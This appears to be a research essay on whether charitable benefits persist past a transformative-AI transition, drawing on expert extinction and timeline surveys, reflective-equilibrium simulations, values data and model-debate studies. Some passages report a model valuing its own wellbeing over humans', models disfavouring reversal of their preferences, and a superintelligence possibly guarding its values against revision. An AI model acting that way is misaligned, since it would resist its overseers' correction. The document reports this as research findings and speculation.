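Trade can fail in ways that reflection on values wouldn't fix. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for a minority concern. A majority could ban something that it doesn't care about but others value highly. People could also make threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, might threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good on many moral views. Forethought hasn't studied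 threats in depth, and notes that researchers are reluctant to publish on them because learning about threats may make them more likely.

### Two ways reflection could work

A toy example shows that whether reflection leads to the same values from any start can depend on the process. Let x be the weight a society gives to some moral concern, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as it deserves. Each round of reflection changes x by a fixed rule. Under one rule, x becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which halves its distance from 1. Under another, x becomes 3x² − 2x³, which moves x towards 0 if it starts below 0.5 and towards 1 if it starts above 0.5.

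| Rounds of reflection | First rule, start at 0.4 | First rule, start at 0.6 | Second rule, start at 0.4 | Second rule, start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 6 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Suppose a campaign before the transition moves society from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the first rule, the reset claim is true in the long run, because society ends at 1 either way. The campaign still helps its beneficiaries in the meantime. Some of its effect also remains if society makes irreversible choices before reflection is complete, with half left after one round and an eighth after three. An advocate who believed in this rule should worry less about changing opinions and more about keeping those choices open.

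Under the second rule, society ends at 1 with the same campaign and at 0 without it, so a change of 0.2 grows into a change of 1. But a campaign that moves society from 0.1 to 0.3 has no lasting effect unless someone else's work later moves society past 0.5, and one that moves it from 0.7 to 0.9 has no lasting effect unless it protects against a later fall below 0.5.

Advocates would rarely know how close society was to the threshold. Suppose society is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a campaign moves it up by 0.02. The campaign has about a 2% chance of carrying society across 0.5, and crossing is worth 1, so the expected gain is 0.02. The campaign would have achieved the same gain without any reflection, so the retained share of its later effect is 100%. If the advocates knew that society was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of crossing would be 10% and the retained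 share 500%. Someone who had no idea where society stood, and thought the two rules equally likely, would expect the campaign to keep half of its later effect.

Societies could also converge on bad values. If x became 0.5x in every round, all societies would end at 0, and advocates could not prevent this by changing the starting values. They would have to change the rule, perhaps by influencing who trains the AI advisers, whose interests the reflection includes, or whether people can exclude some conclusions. If one set of advisers led every society to 1 and another led every society to 0, present values would still matter because they would affect which advisers were chosen.

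Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible, though they don't think it is assured. They calculate that if values hardly converge at all, someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold would still secure only about a millionth of the value they could get by controlling everything. If many kinds of minds can converge, the future is worth much more, and they think a person could do more good by making humanity more likely to survive and reflect well. For an advocate, that might mean supporting a law that lets later generations reconsider how they treat digital minds, even if it doesn't change today's opinions about them.

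## Expert surveys and forecasts of extinction, timing and growth

How much of a project's later benefit survives depends on how likely transformative AI is to kill everyone, when it will arrive and how fast it will make the economy grow. Nobody can measure these in advance, so donors who want numbers mostly take them from surveys of AI researchers, economists and forecasters with good track records.

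### What AI researchers answer about extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

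Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023 the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

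These estimates cover both extinction and a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, which people might survive. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to split their answer between the two outcomes, so 10% is an upper limit on the median respondent's estimate of extinction risk.

The question also had no time limit. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a version limited to the next hundred years, and the median was still 5%. This suggests that most respondents either expected any catastrophe to happen within the century or paid little attention to the time limit.

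Researchers can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open-ended question.

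### Catastrophes that leave survivors

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists in several risks took part alongside superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

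The specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century lower, at about 3%, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) cites from the tournament. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, individual estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe of the same size. Each panellist considered two possible worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's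 answers were:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid row gives roughly the risk if transformative AI arrives, whereas the AI Impacts median also allows for the chance that it never does. Someone who gave the rapid world a 20% chance and used the slow row for the remaining 80% would put the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6%.

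Even the 10% in the rapid row is an upper limit on the probability of extinction, because a disaster that killed a billion people would meet the definition and leave more than seven billion alive. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would push governments to act before anything that large could happen.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But according to MIT Sloan, the definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed no one would count, so this result can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk.

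### The highest estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), they argue that AI will not stop at human level, that the goals developers specify in training will no longer matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a network they have grown rather than designed.

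Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage. Soares told Scripps News that he thinks the death of literally everyone is "the most likely outcome" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

The book's claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader might put the chance of extinction at 95% if that happens, but also hope that governments will stop anyone from building it. The relevant figure for a benefit due after the transition is still 95%, because a benefit can come after the transition only if the transition happens.

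Some people inside the AI companies give lower figures but with short deadlines. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

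Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims need to be falsifiable and that these claims about extinction are not. She is right that nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. But parts of the argument can be tested, such as whether training gives systems the goals their makers intended. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus takes so many exact steps that an AI's attempt would more likely fail than work. This is a reason to lower estimates of the risk of extinction, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on any single method of killing people.

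### How the wording changes the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction using four versions of the question. Its *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that the finding is robust, which is fair if the finding is only that researchers don't consider the risk negligible. But a change of wording that doubles the median estimate matters when the estimate is used to discount a benefit.

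Much larger effects are possible. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published the same year, respondents asked for a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, they gave a median of roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who write a percentage tend to choose a whole number, and even 1% is a large risk of extinction. The answer format may affect specialists less, but assuming so without testing them would be unwise.

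LEAP had a different problem with an early question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error, as a reader noted in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

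### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasts of dates depend even more on definitions. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest round.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. In the latest round, the date was 2098, 56 years after the date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates ought to be close, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts does not know why they are so far apart. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for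 occupations.

The analysts' choices affect the dates too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to choose what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

The newest large forecast comes from LEAP, which questioned its panel in April and May 2026. It counts a system as AGI if companies can buy it, it costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts'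 median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047.

LEAP's question about how important AI will be by 2040 matches transformative AI more closely than these definitions do. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which Level 8 is for technologies such as electricity, Level 9 for agriculture and Level 10 for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance. These add up to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if the industrial revolution belongs at Level 9, or 70% if it belongs at Level 8.

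People who work on existential risk tend to expect AGI sooner. Among 59 who answered a February 2026 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The table shows how much of a project's benefit would come before the transition on each of these dates, if the benefits start in 2027 and are the same every year. It assumes the transition happens at the end of the given year, although AGI might take years to remake the economy.

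| Date of the transition | Three years of protection from a bed net | Thirty years of a cage-free pledge | Sixty more years for a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| 2042 | 100% | 53% | 27% |
| 2050 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 2098 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the transition comes in 2050 rather than 2033, the share of the pledge's benefit that comes before it rises from 23% to 80%. Most changes in the extinction estimate would have a smaller effect.

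A single date is also a poor substitute for the whole forecast. Someone who held all of LEAP's median views would see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 20% between then and 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2065, 20% later in the century and 20% that it does not arrive before 2100. If the chance is spread evenly within each period, the child can expect about 34 years before the transition, or 57% of the sixty years. Using only the median date of 2050 gives 24 years, because it ignores the chance that AGI comes much later or not at all.

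### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, compares forecasts for the American economy. The sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters generally expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

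The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, with systems that surpass humans at many mental and physical tasks. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they expected that in that case growth would reach 3.5% a year by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, and there would be about ten million fewer jobs. Growth of 3.5% doubles an economy in twenty years. The models of full automation in Davidson's report and in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper can produce growth nearly ten times as fast.

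Those surveyed disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do by 2030 accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in their growth forecasts. Economists who expect little change might have weak links in mind, or they might find it hard to imagine growth unlike anything in their data.

LEAP asked its panel a similar question in June and July 2026, and the answers were somewhat higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth in 2050 of 5% in advanced economies and about 6% in developing ones. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in developing ones. Even those figures are little more than a third of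 the threshold for explosive growth. The growth version of the reset claim therefore requires explosive growth, which the median panellist considers unlikely even after AI has matched the best humans.

The same panellists don't expect AI to finish the work of health charities quickly either. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists said these deaths would persist because of poverty and weak health systems rather than a lack of treatments. If they are right, a programme that strengthens a country's clinics might still be saving lives in 2050, even with very capable AI.

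### From the estimates to retained shares

If a benefit comes entirely after the transition and ends if humanity does, its retained share is the chance that humanity survives the transition. The table treats each estimate as the risk from a single transition and assumes no risk afterwards.

| Estimate | Chance that everyone dies | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Low: superforecasters in 2022, AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 98% |
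| Middle: AI Impacts' latest median | 10% | 90% |
| High: a figure in the spirit of Yudkowsky and Soares | 95% | 5% |

The low and middle figures include outcomes that some or all people would survive, which makes these shares too low. But the figures are also overall risks, which makes the shares too high, because the figures may be low partly because forecasters doubt that transformative AI will arrive at all. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of a transition at 80% must think the risk is 12.5% if the transition comes, so the retained share is 87.5%. If they put the chance of a transition at 40%, the risk would be 25% and the retained share 75%.

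Hubinger's estimate needs the same correction. If he thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within the ten years his estimate covers, his figure of more than 10% would imply a risk above 20% once it arrives, and a retained share below 80%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not take part. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, only about 5% of everyone invited would have put it at 10% or above, compared with 51% of respondents. That assumption is extreme, but the response rate is too low to rule it out. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, similarly suspected that researchers who weren't worried had ignored the invitation to the 2023 round, in which 15% responded. AI Impacts had checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that doesn't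 show whether the worried members of each group were more likely to reply.

Selection could also bias the results in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early.

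Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers put a version of AI Impacts' question to the audience. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but they thought the main reasons for the difference probably included the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. Among the 59 existential-risk specialists surveyed in February 2026, the median probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%.

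Forecasters usually get better by finding out when they were wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, but nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. On shorter-term questions about AI, recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

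That is a good reason to give somewhat more weight to early dates, but it is only one measure of software skill, and a forecaster can underestimate progress without overestimating the chance of survival. The grounds for the extinction estimates are much weaker. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that even the researchers who ran the 2023 survey warned that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

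Medians also hide how little the experts agree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A donor who uses only the median ignores both, so it would be better to repeat the calculation with several estimates and see whether the choice between projects changes. If we take the 2022 tournament's range for extinction, from one in a million to 37%, as the risk from the transition, a benefit due afterwards keeps between 63% and nearly all of its expected value.

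## Simulations and experiments: whether different starting values converge

The benevolent version of the reset claim depends on whether people or AI systems with different values would end up with the same ones after reflection. Forecasts of extinction and growth don't answer this question. Researchers can't observe a superintelligence reflecting, but they can simulate simple forms of reflection, and they have data on how the values of people and AI models have changed so far.

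### A computer model of reflection

Many philosophers reason about ethics by reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises whatever fits badly until principles and judgements agree. For decades, descriptions of the method were too vague for a computer to follow. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into exact steps.

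In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences together with the logical links between them. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles chosen from the same list. The agent tries to maximise

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how much of what the agent accepted at the start it still accepts. Their weights, a, s and f, add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

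One of their examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies that 3, 4 and 5 are true and 6 is false. Sentence 2 implies that 5, 6 and 7 are true and 4 is false, so no consistent theory can include both 1 and 2. An agent ends with sentence 1 as its only principle whether it starts by accepting 3, 4 and 5, by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, or by accepting 3, 4, 5 and 7 and rejecting 6. But an agent that starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 can end with either sentence 1 or sentence 2 as its principle, because the two score equally well and the computer breaks the tie at random.

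Critics say that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because people keep the prejudices they began with. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight f, which they set at 0.1. This weight also matters for the reset claim. If f is zero, the starting commitments drop out of the score, so the best-scoring positions are the same for every agent that faces the same arguments and uses the same a and s. But then nothing in the score ties the agent's final values to what it originally cared about. Whoever designs the reflection must choose f, which partly determines how much agents converge.

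### Two agents on the same topic

A larger set of simulations with this model tested whether agents with different starting commitments end up agreeing. It used 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments. On 2,444 of the topics, each set led to exactly one full equilibrium, a best-scoring position in which the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else. The two agents reached the same equilibrium on 648 of these topics, or 27%.

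A looser test is whether someone could accept both agents' views without contradiction. Only 7% of the pairs passed this test before reflection, compared with 31% afterwards, so most still conflicted. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

Further simulations covered every possible starting point on 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. Yet on every topic, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. Reflection greatly reduced the number of overall views but did not settle any single question for everybody. This gives an advocate little reason to expect that reflection would bring people to agree on one particular question, such as whether the suffering of hens matters.

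These agents have some advantages over real people, since they all know the same arguments and judge theories by the same standards. But they never talk to each other, and their random starting points probably have less in common than most people's values do. Their topic is also tiny, with only seven sentences, while a philosopher who applied the method to the precautionary principle needed more than a hundred. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested the model alongside three variants and concluded that the choice between them depends on the context. So the 27% describes one version of the model and isn't an estimate of how often people would agree.

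Baumgaertner and Lassiter got a more pessimistic result from a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). Ten agents consider cases one at a time, each described by five yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. For example, it might accept every case that differs from the central one in at most one feature. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, it can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the case. The model guarantees that each agent eventually reaches an equilibrium.

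When the agents began with different rules, they ended in close to ten different equilibria on average. Even agents that began with the same rule tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another occasion to change the rule. Agents did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they began with the same rule, considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in the same way, ranked the features alike and had the same number of intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would meet all these conditions.

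Part of the pessimism comes from counting two agents as having different equilibria when their rules differ in a single feature, even if they agree about most cases. The agents also never reopen a case they have decided, though a careful thinker would. In most of the simulations, the intuitions are random, so there is no moral truth for the agents to discover.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tested agents whose intuitions followed a pattern, in which a case could seem acceptable only if it had one particular feature. This is a little like giving every agent a hint about the same moral truth. The pattern brought the agents closer together when they had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer, but made no visible difference when they had more. A moral realist could answer that a superintelligence would have much better evidence than one clue among many random intuitions.

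### Forty years of national values

The World Values Survey has measured people's values since 1981. Forty of its questions appeared in every round up to 2022, and the 76 countries that took part at least twice had more than 400,000 respondents in total. If wealth, education and contact with foreigners led every society to the same values, these countries' average answers should have moved closer together.

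Instead, the countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between them grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Most of the change came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

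Canada and Hong Kong show that similar wealth need not produce similar values. Both had incomes of about $25,000 a person in 2000, which had roughly doubled by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement that homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

But both places moved in the same direction, and they might be heading for the same end point at different speeds. Suppose one society starts at 0.4 and halves its distance from 1 every decade, while another starts at 0.3 and closes a tenth of its remaining distance each decade. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.44 in three decades and doesn't fall below 0.1 again until the nineteenth decade. Forty years of data aren't enough to tell this slow convergence from permanent disagreement.

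Views about obedience moved in opposite directions in Australia and Pakistan, which is harder to explain by different speeds of change. When the survey first covered Australia, 39% of respondents there named obedience as an important quality in children, compared with 32% in Pakistan. In the latest results, the figures were 18% in Australia and 49% in Pakistan.

The survey is fairly good evidence that greater wealth and trade alone will not bring societies to agree. It is weak evidence about whether reflection would, because religion, politics and migration all affect people's answers, and nobody gave the respondents better information or years to think. But the differences matter directly for an AI that satisfies people's present preferences.

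### Language models that grow more alike

Language models seem to provide better evidence for convergence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each outcome. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more similar preferences, even when different companies had built them. Most of the models also took similar positions on 150 US policy proposals.

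If this trend continued, the AI systems that arrived with the transition might all have much the same values. That would support the reset claim only if those values didn't depend on the society that built the systems. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that they do, suggesting that the models agree because their developers trained them on overlapping collections of text. A civilisation with different books and websites might have produced models that agreed on different values.

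Some of the preferences also look nothing like the result of careful moral thought. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny favouring one country's people over another's.

In *Utility Engineering*, larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This doesn't show that they would resist retraining, but a superintelligence that wanted to keep its first values might cut reflection short. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell. At least at that level of ability, a model's values still depended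 on what its developers chose to train into it.

### When models argue about right and wrong

Similar answers don't show whether exchanging reasons would bring models closer to agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this with 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided readers most. The main debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

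In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and gave new verdicts, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of the disputes, agreed after debate on another 25%, and never agreed on 9%. Debate resolved about 72% of their initial disagreements, compared with a little over 60% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to give more similar reasons for it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list the values behind each explanation, such as empathy or honest communication. The overlap between the values listed for the two debating models grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement.

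The agreement is less encouraging because of how the models reached it. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28%. In the 1,000 debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41%. If good arguments produced the agreement, GPT-4.1 must have had the better argument almost every time.

In the second format, the models answered in turn. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time. This fell to 40% when the same models judged the same disputes in the reverse order. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when both answered at once, but it usually followed a verdict it had already seen.

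*Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the related worry that models may write polished reconciliations of views that still conflict, or retreat into abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. The Reddit experiment made it harder to retreat into abstractions, since each model had to choose a verdict. But a model could still concede without a good reason. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often.

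These debates also differ from reflection that permanently changes a mind's values. A model that concedes in one debate starts the next with the same trained values, because the debate changes only the text it is reading. A superintelligence might revise its values and use the revised values in all its later thinking, so small changes could build on one another over a very long time.

### Shared data or reasoning?

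Part of the growing similarity between models might come from measurement. If two weak models have the same underlying preferences but answer half the questions more or less at random, their measured preferences will be quite different. If more capable versions make fewer random choices, they will look more alike even though their values haven't changed. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models choose more consistently. The debates offer a similar hint. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to agree with the main models in 28–31% of debates, about twice as often as a larger version, and often kept switching verdicts.

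Later training could also make models more alike. Developers adjust a model using human ratings or a written list of principles, and they may all aim for a polite, cautious and broadly acceptable assistant. If so, the similarity reflects what the companies want and what their customers will tolerate.

Reasoning could still play a role. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats a language model's attempts to improve itself as a form of reflective equilibrium, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. So a model might learn something by making its beliefs fit together that it wouldn't learn by repeating its training text. But researchers can check accuracy only on questions with known answers, and ethics has no agreed set of answers.

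If shared text causes the similarity, models trained on very different text should keep different values as they become more capable. If reasoning causes it, those models' values should still converge, and each model should move further in that direction when it has more time to think. I think shared text is the more likely cause of the present results, because the models were already similar before they reflected at length.

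### An experiment to tell one end point from several

In a better test, researchers would train different values into many copies of one model. Half the copies might give animals' interests great weight and the other half almost none. Each copy would then reflect alone on arguments and hard cases, in a random order, and researchers would retrain it on its revised judgements. After many rounds, they would compare the copies' answers to moral questions none of them had seen.

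The random order tests Carlsmith's worry that the order of the arguments can change where one person's reflection ends. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment, raises the further possibility that a person's moral views never settle. Comparing copies that started with the same values would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Copies that started with the same values | Copies that started with different values | Likely explanation |
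|---|---|---|
| End together | End together | One end point |
| End together | End apart | Starting values decide |
| End apart | End no further apart than the others | Order or chance decides |
| Keep changing | Keep changing | No stable end point within the test |

The first result could still be misleading, because retraining might erase the new values and return every copy to the original model's values. To check, researchers would need a second original model, trained on different text. Suppose the first model's weight for animals is 0.5 and the second's is 0.2, and researchers set the copies of both at 0.1 or 0.9. If the first model's copies all end near 0.5 and the second's near 0.2, the original training decides the outcome. If every copy of both models ends near 0.7, that would be evidence for a common end point. Researchers should also retrain some copies on the same amount of neutral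 text, to show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

A smaller version could use people. Deliberative polls such as America in One Room measure opinions before and after informed discussion. Organisers could give groups the same arguments in different orders and compare them with people who had no discussion. If the order changed where the groups ended up, good information and honest debate would not be enough to bring people to the same view. If the order made no difference and opposing sides still moved closer, the next step would be to ask the same people again a year later, since agreement reached in a friendly setting may not last.

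## Economic observations: whether growth is accelerating and reaches the poor

Two premises of the growth version concern things economists already measure. The first is that explosive growth is coming soon, and the second is that the new wealth will reach poor people or others willing to spend it on them. The United States is a good place to look for early signs of explosive growth because several leading AI companies are based there.

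### American productivity

Productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew 3.7% while hours worked hardly changed, so nearly all of the growth came from higher productivity.

An annualized rate shows how much growth there would be if one quarter's pace lasted all year, which it rarely does. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) gave annualized rates of 4.1% and 4.9% for the second and third quarters of 2025. But productivity grew by only 2.3% in all of 2025, according to revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), from the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet. It grew by 3.2% in 2024 and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter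 of 2026. Output rose by 2.3% over those same four quarters. It would have to rise by almost 7% every quarter to grow by 30% a year.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. AI may have contributed recently, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. If the extra 0.7 percentage points a year lasted twenty years, output per hour would be about 15% higher than at the old rate. Explosive growth would multiply output by about 190 over the same period.

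Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't rule out a growth explosion later, because the tasks AI can't yet do could hold output back until almost everything is automated. But in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth passes 6% by 2030, so a few more years of ordinary growth could be strong evidence against it.

Some studies of workers have also found little benefit, although they are already old by the standards of AI. State Street, an investment company, cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with access to AI tools from early 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish payroll records two years after ChatGPT's release and found no significant effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out effects larger than 2%.

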